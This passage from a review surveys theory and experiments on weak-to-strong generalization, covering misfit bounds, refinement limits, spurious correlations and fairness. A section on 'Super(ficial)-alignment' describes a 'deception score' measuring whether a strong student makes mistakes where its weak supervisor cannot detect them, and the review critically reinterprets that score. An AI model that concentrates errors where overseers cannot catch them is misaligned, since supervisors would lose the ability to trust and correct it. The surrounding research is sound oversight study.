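Most of these training methods came from trial and error. Burns and colleagues also wanted a theory, ideally one that would tell developers how far to trust a student when nobody has correct labels to test it. Theorists began publishing answers in May 2024. To get exact proofs, they study models much simpler than a language model, so how well their results apply to language models depends heavily on which features of real training they keep.

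The theories differ mainly over what keeps the student from copying the teacher's errors.

### Misfit

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, which is the disagreement that remains between the student and the weak labels after training.

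Their theorem covers regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a chemical's solubility in water. Error is the average squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers. Pretraining has fixed the student's internal representation of each input, so fine-tuning only chooses a function that turns this representation into a prediction. It chooses the available function whose predictions come closest to the teacher's labels.

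The theorem makes two assumptions about the functions available to the student. They must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also available, which is true when fine-tuning changes only the model's last linear layer. The set must also contain the truth, a function that gives the correct answer every time. Then:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

In a simple example, a task has two questions whose correct answers are 3 and 0, written as the point (3, 0). The student can give any answer to the first question but always answers 0 to the second, so its options are the points (a, 0). The teacher answers (2, 2), so its error, the sum of the squared differences from the correct answers, is (2 − 3)² + (2 − 0)² = 5. The student's closest option to the teacher's answers is (2, 0), which leaves a misfit of 4 between them. The student's own error is (2 − 3)² = 1, which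 equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student copies the teacher's mistake on the first question but is unable to copy the one on the second.

The proof uses the geometry of projection, which means finding the closest point in a set. Call the teacher's answers t, the student's s and the correct ones c. Both s and c are in the convex set, so the student could move a small fraction λ of the way from s towards c. Its squared distance from the teacher would then be:

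|t − s|² − 2λ (t − s)·(c − s) + λ² |c − s|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Since s is already the closest option to t, this move cannot reduce the distance. When λ is tiny the last term hardly counts, so (t − s)·(c − s) must be zero or negative. In other words, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The teacher's error is:

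|t − c|² = |t − s|² + |s − c|² − 2 (t − s)·(c − s)

The last part is never negative, so the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, which is the theorem. In the example the angle is 90 degrees, so the teacher's error equals that sum.

Developers can measure misfit without correct labels, but it seems to give the estimate Burns and colleagues wanted only if the truth is among the student's options, which developers can't check. Suppose the correct answers were (3, 2). The teacher and student would answer as before and the misfit would still be 4, but the teacher's error would be 1 and the student's 5. A second version of the theorem allows for a student that can only get close to the truth by adding a correction that grows with √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could achieve. If ε is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so a small shortfall in the student can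 cancel a modest gain.

Charikar and his co-authors tested the idea on three sets of molecules. The student was a 12-layer model pretrained on chemical data, and its teachers had two layers and much less pretraining. The student's gains over its teachers were close to the misfit. The same was largely true when language models with 110 million and 335 million parameters scored essays by English learners and French reviews of public services. In all these tests, fine-tuning changed only the last layer, as the theorem requires.

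The researchers also used the theorem to choose among eight teachers, picking the one whose error minus the misfit was lowest. This teacher produced the best student on two of the three molecule datasets. On the third, the chosen teacher's student had an error of 5.0, while the best student had 3.8. Some of the calculated limits on the student's error were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the corrections in the second version of the theorem must have been large. The method also requires correct labels, because it uses each teacher's true error.

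In another experiment, when pretraining data was scarce, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one. The larger network then did worse than its small teacher, by about the amount of the misfit. Misfit corresponds to an improvement only if the student is the stronger model on the task, which size alone doesn't guarantee.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) later extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and a measure closely related to the cross-entropy OpenAI used.

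### Correcting scattered mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explained the student's gain over its teacher in classification by similarity between examples. A student that treats similar inputs alike cannot easily copy a teacher's mistake on one input if the teacher labelled similar inputs correctly. Their theorem depends on how robust the student is and on a property of the data called expansion. A student is robust on an example if it gives the same answer to all of that example's neighbours, such as paraphrases of a sentence.

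Expansion, written c, measures how many wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose c is 0.8 and the student is right about half of the correctly labelled examples. The neighbours of that half must include at least 40% of the wrongly labelled examples. A robust student gives neighbours the same answer, so it gets those right too, despite their wrong labels.

If the student is robust everywhere and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, the theorem gives:

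student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples, c is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 15% of the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 15% − 4% = 11%. The theorem adds a penalty for examples on which the student is not robust.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, using their rule about the words "incredible" and "horrible" as the teacher. The rule was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews it labelled, and they measured an expansion of 0.85. A tighter version of the theorem gave an upper bound of 5% on the student's error, and the highest error in five runs was 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and expansion was only 0.50. The upper bound was 37%, higher than the rule's own error, so the theorem did not guarantee any improvement. The student's highest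 error was 35%.

The theory correctly separated a case in which the student corrected its teacher from one in which it did not. This is encouraging, but the test used only one dataset and a very crude teacher. Measuring expansion also required correct labels. Finding the group of examples with the lowest expansion is too hard to do exactly, so the researchers searched using random trials, and the true expansion may be lower than they measured.

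Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, built on this theorem to ask which training examples produce the gain. They distinguished easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard ones, which only the student can use. In film reviews, the word "horrible" might be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one. The teacher labels a sarcastic review correctly if it also contains "horrible". The student can learn from such reviews that sarcasm signals a bad review, and can then correctly label sarcastic reviews that don't contain the word, even though the teacher mislabels them.

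The gain therefore depends on overlap density, the share of examples containing both patterns. Shin and colleagues estimate it without correct labels. They assume that examples on which the teacher has low confidence contain only the hard pattern, and then count a remaining example as overlapping if the student represents it similarly to these hard-only examples.

They tested this on 19 datasets with the same Qwen teacher and Llama student as EleutherAI. When they raised the share of overlapping examples in the training data, the student's accuracy generally rose. The student could do worse than its teacher when there were few such examples, and it approached the strong ceiling when there were many. Results on datasets with little overlap were harder to interpret, because selecting only overlapping examples left very little to train on. The theory may help explain why EleutherAI's results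 varied so much between datasets, although the estimate of overlap is uncertain.

### Features that the teacher lacks or shares

Some theories attribute the student's advantage to features, the properties of an input that a model has learned to represent. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies a teacher whose labels are barely better than chance. Both models are linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly. The teacher learns from a few correct labels, and the student learns from many more labels produced by the teacher. The student's features also emphasise the direction that determines the right answer more strongly than the teacher's do.

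As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, but it also ends up guessing if it has too few. The student can outperform the teacher even though it could represent the teacher's function exactly. Each weak label contains a small signal of the truth, and over many labels these signals add up in the direction the student emphasises. The errors are spread over many other directions, where they barely affect the answer to a new question. Theorists call this benign overfitting because the model fits wrong labels without much harm.

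In some versions of the problem, the student would fail if trained on the teacher's small set of correct labels. Many very inaccurate labels can therefore be more useful than a few correct ones, at least for a student whose features already point towards the answer. Wu and Sahai assume such features and idealised, normally distributed data, so their theorem shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs in language models.

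*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain conditions, a student can match almost any weak labels on its training examples. The misfit on those examples would then be close to zero whatever the teacher's quality. Anyone using misfit to estimate a gain therefore has to measure it on new examples, as Charikar and his co-authors did.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, asked why a student improves on its teacher even at tasks that both models can do well. They studied errors caused by noise in the teacher's training labels. In their example, the models identify a car's make from a photograph. The teacher relies on the car's overall design, which requires many features, while the student relies on its logo, which requires few. The noise causes the teacher to misidentify some designs. These mistakes have little to do with the logos,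 so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out.

The number of features a model needs for the task is its intrinsic dimension. Let this be d_w for the teacher and d_s for the student, with an overlap of k features. The teacher trains on n correct but noisy labels, and the student on N weak ones. The teacher's error from noise is proportional to d_w/n. The student's is proportional to:

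k/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − k)/n

The first term is noise in the shared features, which passes to the student in full. The second is noise in the teacher's other features, which shrinks as the number of weak labels grows. Suppose the teacher needs 100 features and the student 20, with 10 in common, and the teacher trains on 1,000 labels and the student on 2,000 weak labels. The teacher's error from noise is 0.1. The student's is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0109, about a ninth as much. Doubling the number of weak labels would barely help, because nearly all the student's error comes from the shared features.

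Dong and colleagues report supporting results from experiments on image and language tasks. They also cite experiments by Goel and others, in which students gained less from teachers that resembled them. The formula leaves out errors that come from a model's inability to do the task, which they assume are small. That assumption may hold for many of OpenAI's language tasks, but when a teacher plays chess badly, some of its errors come from inability rather than noisy labels.

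### A limit on the gain

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), by Medvedev, Lyu, Arora, Li and two others, shows that a student can outperform its teacher without any pretraining, simply by being larger, and that there is a limit to how much it can gain. A Fast Grant probably helped to fund the work. Oliveira and Paquette's *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* studies the same experiment and identifies cases in which the student reaches that limit.

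Both models in this experiment are networks of the form:

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ wᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

Each of the network's m neurons multiplies the input x by a fixed set of random numbers uᵢ and passes the result through a simple function σ. Training changes only the weights wᵢ that combine the neurons' outputs. The teacher has a limited number of neurons but unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from its size. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts with its weights at zero and gradually learns to match the teacher.

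Any function of x can be split into components, as a sound can be split into frequencies, and the student learns some components faster than others. After training for a time t, it has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component whose learning speed is ψ. Suppose the truth lies in a component with speed 1, and some of the teacher's errors lie in one with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has copied 99% of the first and only 5% of the second. At t = 500, it has copied 99% of those errors too. If training continued forever, the student would become an exact copy of its teacher, so its advantage comes entirely from stopping early.

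The limit arises because a small teacher's output contains only part of the true function. Let E be the teacher's squared error, on a scale where a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The best possible teacher is the projection of the true function onto the functions its neurons can express, so its output contains a share 1 − E of the true function. The missing share, E, contributes E² to the squared error. The remaining E − E² comes from parts of the teacher's output that are not in the true function.

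Stopping training early can keep the student from learning what the teacher added, but it cannot restore what the teacher left out. If the teacher's error is E, the student's error is therefore at least E². For example, when the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. This argument assumes that the truth lies in a single component, but Medvedev and colleagues proved the limit more generally.

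Oliveira and Paquette showed that if the teacher's error is E, the student's error can get within a constant factor of E² when the true pattern has a single level of complexity and the teacher is large enough to learn it. For a quadratic pattern in 100-dimensional inputs, a teacher with a million neurons would have an error of roughly 1/100 and the student roughly 1/10,000. Their result assumes that a simplified formula accurately describes the random networks, and the formula closely matched their simulations.

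In this model, the limit also caps the PGR, even for an infinitely large student. The student could learn the truth perfectly from correct labels, so the strong ceiling has zero error and the PGR, measured by squared error, is at most 1 − E. The maximum PGR is therefore 0.9 for a teacher with an error of 0.1, but only 0.5 for a teacher with an error of 0.5.

Reaching the limit requires stopping training at the right time, which depends on how complex the truth is and how large the teacher's error is. Developers without correct labels know neither, a difficulty Burns and colleagues had also run into. Oliveira and Paquette found that if the truth combines simple and complex parts, each part may need a different stopping time, and the gain can fall well short of the limit.

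### What pretraining contributes

Yao and colleagues found that language models needed enough pretraining before they could outperform their teachers. This seems to contradict the result that a student can gain without pretraining, but their theory explains the difference. In their model, the correct answer depends on a single hidden direction in the input, and the relationship has no simple linear or quadratic trend.

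When inputs have many dimensions, a randomly chosen starting direction is almost unrelated to the right one. With a million dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, training cannot strengthen such a weak match, and the student fails even with correct labels.

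Pretraining helps by finding the strongest pattern in unlabelled data. If this pattern is close enough to the hidden direction, fine-tuning starts in a region where the weak labels pull the student towards the truth. The pull weakens as the student gets closer, while bias in the teacher's labels can push it off course, so the student improves at first and then stalls at a point that depends on the teacher. If μ is the strength of the pull and φ the largest possible bias, progress is guaranteed only until the distance from the truth is about φ/μ.

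The proof guarantees this only if the student starts very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the functions the researchers worked out. In simulations, the student could start up to about 50 degrees away. In the language models they tested, Pythia and OLMo, the ability to outperform a teacher appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining. This ability also tended to rise as the models came to represent concepts as straight directions in their internal activations. That fits the theory, but both changes could simply result from more pretraining.

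Medvedev's team and Yao's therefore describe different problems. In the random networks that Medvedev's team studied, the student has unlimited data and a target function it can already express with its fixed features. Yao's team chose a task that is hard to learn from scratch and limited the data. Some weak-to-strong gains do not require pretraining, as Guo's results with image models had also shown, but most of the tasks that matter in language models probably do.

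In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) looked at what the student already knows when fine-tuning begins. Their student is a reward model with several skills. For each skill, pretraining has narrowed the relevant direction down to a small group of dimensions but has not identified it exactly. The teacher is a small network specialised in one skill. The student generates its own inputs, mostly within the group of dimensions for that skill, and trains on the teacher's scores for them.

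If that group has s dimensions, the student needs roughly s^1.5 examples to find the direction, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. For 100 dimensions, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Burns and colleagues had suggested that weak labels only need to indicate which of the student's abilities a task requires, and this theorem gives one way that could work.

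The student also keeps its other skills, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct rewards makes it forget skills similar to the one it is learning. However, the ordinary version also uses unfocused inputs and leaves out a mathematical transformation of the scores, so the weak labels may explain little of the difference. Awano and Suzuki proved that the student learns the teacher's skill and keeps its own, but not that it finds the direction more accurately than the teacher did. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

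*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that a student without pretraining can outperform its teacher by learning new features during training. The teacher is a linear image network, and the student is a two-layer network that can also learn nonlinear patterns. The paper is one of a small number of theoretical works in which the student's features change, as they do in full fine-tuning.

### Too many weak labels

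Zeinalpour and Najafi removed nearly every advantage a student might have in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (September 2026). In their first setup, teacher and student are linear models with the same features and training rule, and neither stops training early. The student can still outperform the teacher if it trains on the right number of weak labels.

With no weak labels, the student predicts 0 for every input. With at least as many labels as features, it recovers the teacher's function exactly, including its errors. In between, the labels determine only part of the function, and the training rule sets the rest to zero. The student therefore loses some of the teacher's useful signal and some of its noise, and it outperforms the teacher if it loses more noise than signal. Depending on the amount of noise and how the data vary across the features, this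 can happen at any number of labels below the number of features, only within a narrower range, or in two separate ranges.

In their second model, the student has more features than the teacher, and it gains from a bottleneck in either weak labels or its own features, whichever is scarcer. If labels are scarcer, adding too many removes the gain. More labels help when features are scarcer, but only if the student is large enough. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and others, in which students eventually lost their advantage as they trained on more of a teacher's labels. The study didn't test this explanation, and the students may have overfitted for other reasons.

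Several of the earlier theories seem to support the opposite approach, using more weak labels. In Wu and Sahai's theory, more weak labels raise the student's accuracy from chance to nearly perfect, and in Dong's they reduce the noise the student inherits. But in both theories, the student's features differ usefully from the teacher's. If the two models share all their features, Dong's formula leaves the student with exactly the teacher's noise once it has enough labels to learn from, which agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model. Developers would need to know how much two models' features overlap to tell whether more weak labels will help.

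### Choosing a teacher

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved in November that when developers have several possible teachers, the most accurate one can be the wrong choice, because the student inherits only some of each teacher's errors.

In the example with two questions, the correct answers are again (3, 0), and the student can give only answers of the form (a, 0). The first teacher answers (2, 2) and has an error of 5, but its student answers (2, 0) and has an error of 1. A second teacher answers (5, 0) and has an error of 4, which its student copies in full. The less accurate teacher produces the better student because most of that teacher's error is of a kind the student cannot learn. Li and Cai give an example in which two groups of teachers have the same average error, 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6.

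When the student picks its closest available answer, as in the misfit theorem, the exact gain is:

gain = teacher's error that the student filters out − student's error with correct labels

The second term extends the misfit result to students that cannot represent the correct answers exactly. When the correct answers in the example are (3, 2), the student filters out none of the teacher's error, and it would have an error of 4 even if trained on correct labels. The gain is therefore −4, which matches the difference between the teacher's error of 1 and the student's error of 5.

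That version also illustrates the paper's most important result for superalignment, which is that developers may be unable to tell whether training helped or did harm. They see the same teacher answering (2, 2) and the same student answering (2, 0) whether the truth is (3, 0), in which case training helped, or (3, 2), in which case it did harm. Li and Cai proved that this problem remains even with unlimited unlabelled data and as many trial students as developers want to train. Unless developers know enough about how the teachers learned, they need some correct labels to tell the two cases apart.

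Developers may not need many correct answers to choose among teachers or decide how much weight to give each. The number of unknown quantities they have to estimate is at most one fewer than the number of teachers, regardless of the size of the student's representation. This helps when correct answers are expensive, such as when only a few specialists can supply them, but not when nobody can answer the questions.

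The theorem applies to students that respond linearly to their labels, so that training on a mixture of two teachers' labels gives the same mixture of the students each teacher would produce alone. This is true of a linear layer trained on fixed features and of some students whose training is stopped early, but not of full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned language model might therefore gain more from unlabelled data than the theorem suggests, though so far there is little reason to count on it.

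### How well the theories fit together

All of these theories attribute the student's gain to something that limits how closely it can copy its teacher. That limit is the set of functions the student can express in the misfit theorem, and training time in the random networks. These explanations can all be true at once, since a real student might lack some of its teacher's features, treat paraphrases alike, and stop training early.

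The two theorems seem to conflict. In Charikar's misfit theorem, more disagreement between student and teacher means a larger guaranteed gain, but in Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theorem it weakens the guarantee. Charikar's student is able to express the truth and has already come as close to the teacher as it can, so any remaining disagreement reflects the teacher's errors. The other theorem covers students whose disagreement may come from their own errors. Neither result means that making a student disagree more, as the confidence loss does, will improve it.

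The theories also help explain OpenAI's most discouraging experiment, in which adding the teacher's answer to every question nearly eliminated the student's gain. The added answer was a simple feature that reproduced all the teacher's errors, so the student could no longer filter anything out, in Li and Cai's terms. A student could learn to copy human mistakes in the same way. Wu and Sahai's result is somewhat encouraging, because their student could represent all its teacher's errors and still avoid most of them. But those errors were spread across very many directions, and many human errors follow simpler patterns.

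The theories leave out much of language-model training. Most keep the student's features fixed and treat the answer as a single number or category, so they cannot describe a student learning to write a long proof or report. They usually attribute the teacher's errors to noise, limited size or missing features, but a human supervisor may also be misled by the student's persuasive answers. They cover training on weak labels but not the reinforcement learning that a developer then does with the resulting reward model.

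The theories suggest possible reasons why results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks. Perhaps few examples contain both easy and hard patterns, or perhaps the teacher and student share the features that lead them to misjudge an answer. Outsiders cannot test these explanations on OpenAI's original models and preference data.

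## 2024 to 2026: studies of when it fails

Theorists mostly asked when a student can outperform its teacher. Other researchers looked for conditions where it can't, or where it does better on average but gets worse in ways the average doesn't show. Some also measured how the strong model performs without weak labels.

### The untrained student as a baseline

In his December 2023 talk, Burns had conceded that prompting could compete with weak-to-strong training for the largest models. He added that the student models had only been pretrained, so they did not attempt a task by default.

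The PGR compares the student only with its teacher and its ceiling, so it doesn't show whether training on weak labels improved the strong model. Suppose again that the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%, for a PGR of 0.4. If the strong model scores 80% when asked the same questions before that training, the weak labels lowered its score by 8 points, even though the PGR looks like a success.

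This has become more likely since 2023, because many studies now use students that already follow instructions. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports scores for two such students before and after weak training. Llama 3 8B averaged 26.5 on open-ended requests before training, 14.1 after fine-tuning on text from its small teacher, and 16.0 when the confidence loss was used. The Qwen student lost about a third of its score. Even when the teachers had received preference training and outscored the students, imitating them raised each student's average by less than a point.

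Plain weak training also weakened the students' other abilities, and both did worse on all seven standard tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen fell from 80.4% to 75.3% and Llama from 75.3% to 71.1%. The confidence loss reduced most of these declines but left both models three or four points down on GSM8K. The contrastive method kept them within half a point of their starting scores.

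The training text consisted of general requests, so the lower mathematics scores probably reflect forgetting more than a failure to learn mathematics. The study also compared training with the untouched model without searching for the best prompt, and a better prompt might have made weak training look even worse. The contrastive method and one rival comfortably beat the untouched students, so the study doesn't show that weak labels are useless. A study that uses an instruction-trained student should report the student's score before weak training as well as the PGR.

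### Letting the student correct its labels

If imitating weak labels makes a capable student worse, the student could correct the labels before training on them. Researchers call this refinement, and Yang, Ma and Liu's method for mathematics is an example. EleutherAI had little success when its student relabelled classification questions, but refinement has generally done better than plain imitation on written answers.

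Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, asked whether refinement could ever arrive at the correct answers. They treated the problem as transfer learning, in which a model uses plentiful data from one setting to learn about another. The first setting is the strong model as it is now, which developers can query as often as they like. The second is a properly aligned version of that model, and weak labels are the only evidence of how it would answer.

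Their theory assumes that the strong model contains several hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and uses one of them for each answer. Alignment changes only how often it uses each one. This resembles OpenAI's idea that weak labels only need to indicate which existing ability a task calls for.

Somerstep and colleagues set two conditions, following Wu and Sahai. A method's answers must converge on those of the aligned model as the amount of data grows, and the task must be hard enough that neither the strong model's own outputs nor the weak labels would do so alone.

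Neither weak training nor refinement meets the first condition in this theory. In weak training, the student converges to a mix of its prior behavior and the teacher's labels. Both are biased, so more data only brings the student closer to that mix.

Refinement fails for a different reason. It can make the wrong persona less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a model answers politely 20% of the time and rudely otherwise, and developers want it always to be polite. They show it weak examples that a polite persona would be 20 times as likely to produce as a rude one. The odds of politeness rise from 1:4 to 5:1, so about 83% of the refined labels are polite. The other 17% are still rude, however many questions the model relabels. Clearer examples would reduce the rude share, but it would reach zero only if the rude persona could never have produced those examples. If the teacher's quirks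 make its examples look rude, refinement can favour the wrong persona.

The researchers also described a procedure that does converge:

1. Estimate the concepts in the strong model's outputs.
2. Estimate the concepts in the weak labels, and how often each one appears.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the frequencies from the weak labels.

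The result keeps the student's quality and takes only the mixture from the teacher. The procedure requires distinguishable concepts and a teacher whose version of each concept resembles the student's version of that concept more than any other. Somerstep and colleagues called the procedure idealised and doubted it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

They tested a simple version by trying to teach GPT-4o mini a particular persona. They sorted the model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak labels. This taught the persona without reducing accuracy. Training on the weak labels made the model less accurate, while refinement kept it accurate but only partly taught the persona. Two distinct personas are about the easiest case for clustering, so this demonstrates the theory more than it provides a usable method.

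On GSM8K, Somerstep and colleagues compared only the existing methods. Three small models, first trained on good solutions, supplied the labels for training GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training directly on these labels gave the worst results, and the researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned no mathematical reasoning from them. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on answers from the more capable GPT-4o. That gap shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo had more to learn, but not that any method could have taught it with weak labels, because the GPT-4o answers were better data.

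### Biased and unfamiliar data

A teacher may also have learned from an unrepresentative sample. Cows are usually photographed in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to rely on a spurious correlation, recognising the background instead of the animal. It then fails on the minority of photographs with an unusual background, such as a cow on sand.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied the share of such minority cases in the teacher's training data (ℓ) and in the photographs that the teacher labels for the student (u). The share in the test data is t. In the simplest version of their theory, the student has plenty of weak labels, and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The error from the background is then proportional to (t − ℓ)² for the teacher and (u − ℓ)² for the student.

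The table applies these formulas to a balanced test, where t is 0.5.

| Minority share in teacher's data (ℓ) | Minority share in student's data (u) | Teacher's background error | Student's background error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The student does best when its data are as skewed as the teacher's. It loses this advantage when given balanced photographs, as in the second row. In the third row, the student can do worse overall than its teacher if the backgrounds differ enough, and adding more weak labels will not help.

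The teacher's estimate is like a line drawn through scattered points, which is most reliable near the middle of the points. In this simple case, the student learns how the teacher labels an average photograph from the student's own collection. The further that average is from the photographs the teacher was trained on, the less reliable the labels are.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four photo collections, using pairs drawn from five pretrained image models. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the student gained more as its own data became more balanced. When the teacher's data were heavily skewed, the student gained most from similarly skewed data and less as its data became more balanced, even though balancing data is usually good advice.

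Their remedy is to train the student as usual, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those with a more forgiving loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. If p is 0.01, cross-entropy is about 4.6, while this loss with q at 0.5 is 1.8 and cannot exceed 2.

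Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and types of imbalance. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by a relative 21%. The method doesn't need labels showing which examples belong to the minority. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, it worked partly by discarding minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's. This helped in these tests, but developers may be uneasy about discarding the kind of examples a biased teacher has seen too rarely.

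Liu and colleagues assumed that developers usually know how skewed the teacher's data are and can choose the student's data accordingly. This is reasonable when the teacher is a small model with a known training set, but nobody can measure the skew in a human supervisor's experience, because that experience isn't a dataset.

The mismatch can also be much broader than a difference in minority shares. Jeon and colleagues found that students did worse than their teacher on most kinds of damaged photograph. They also compared 20 teachers that differed only in their random seeds. The teachers' accuracy varied far more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which made picking one at random riskier.

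Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN, their method of weighting several teachers, on text. In one experiment, the teachers had learned from Indian medical examinations and labelled questions from American ones. In another, they had learned which of two answers was more helpful and had to judge which was more harmless. Human raters might similarly have to apply familiar standards to a new kind of question. The team reported that RAVEN improved on the best rival method by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on preferences, in relative terms. The image result seems to correspond to recovering about 19% of the gap instead of 12%, so most of the gap remains.

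### Conflicting aims

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once, and the goals can conflict. A model that tries to be as helpful as possible will sometimes help with something harmful. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether giving the student a second, conflicting goal would cause additional mistakes mainly where the teacher could not notice them.

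Their weak teachers learned to recognise the more harmless of two answers, then labelled 4,000 examples for a stronger student. In one version, training also rewarded the student directly when it favoured the harmful answer. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 human judgements about helpfulness. The researchers compared each student with one that had no second goal and counted the cases that only the student with both goals got wrong.

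The paper's "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that occurred in cases where the strong model could identify the right answer and the teacher could not. A model counted as able to identify the right answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%.

The scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model. They were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger teachers. The pattern also appeared when the student was trained only on which answer the teacher preferred, without the teacher's confidence, and in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

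The score measures only where the student's mistakes fell, although the word "deception" suggests that the student knew what its teacher would miss. A simpler explanation is that the second goal can easily change the student's answer where the teacher is unsure, because the teacher's labels there are often weak or wrong. Labels that are confident and correct counteract the second goal.

Yang and colleagues argued that stronger students were more inclined to deceive, because the deception score rose faster than the share of all cases that the student knew and the teacher did not. But the simpler explanation can produce the same result. Suppose the teacher is unsure about half of all cases and every new mistake falls there. If a stronger student knows 60% of those cases instead of 40%, the share of all cases that only the student knows rises from 20% to 30%, while the deception score rises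 from 0.4 to 0.6. This can happen even if the student has no idea of its teacher's limits. It is still bad for a supervisor, because the mistakes fall where the supervisor is least able to find them.

One attempted remedy was to train the student only on labels that were both confident and correct, but this did not lower the score. That result fits the simpler explanation, because the filtering removes the kind of examples that the teacher labeled with low confidence. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size lowered the score to a limited extent, probably because the intermediate model could correctly label some examples that the first teacher could not.

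Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in students with no second goal, compared with students trained on correct labels, but acknowledged that the teacher's wrong labels might explain it. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that students deceive their teachers spontaneously.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a second goal. The closest, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), instead measured the share of the student's mistakes in which the student gave the right answer a probability below 25% while the teacher gave it a probability between 25% and 75%. This measure captures confident mistakes where the teacher was unsure, whether or not the student could have known the right answer.

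Researchers trained Llama models in four ways on two sets of human preferences about safety and harmlessness. When they trained students with reinforcement learning, the reward model learned from the weak teacher's preferences.

| Teacher's training | Student's training | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF | Score on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
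| Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

With the same teacher and dataset, the student trained by reinforcement learning always had the higher score. The size of the effect varied enormously, though, and the kind of teacher that produced the worst result differed from one dataset to the next. Burns and colleagues had asked what happens when developers use a weakly trained reward model for reinforcement learning, but few studies had looked into it.

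Osooli and colleagues suggested tracking how much the student's confidence varies, because this correlated closely with the score (0.93) across the eight results. Some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, since a student whose probabilities all stay near 50% can't make a confident mistake. They called the findings exploratory and did not test whether reducing the variation would reduce the mistakes.

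### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A student can also become more accurate than its teacher without inheriting the teacher's other good qualities. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied four of these: fairness, robustness to changes in writing style, robustness to inputs altered to cause mistakes, and privacy. They measured fairness by how differently a model predicted high incomes for men and women, and tested privacy by trying to extract text from Enron emails that the model had memorised in training.

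The main teacher had 14 million parameters and the student 410 million. The researchers first trained both models normally, then added training for the desired quality to the teacher alone, and finally to both. They checked whether students did better than their teachers on each quality.

The student was more robust to writing style than the teacher in all three versions, whether neither model, only the teacher, or both had extra training. When only the teacher had it, the teacher scored 72% and the student 75%. The student was also more robust to altered inputs when neither or both models had the extra training. When only the teacher had it, the teacher's score rose from 71% to 78% and the student could not match it. The student was fairer than the teacher only when both had the extra training. Improving fairness and robustness to altered inputs reduced accuracy by at most 1.5%.

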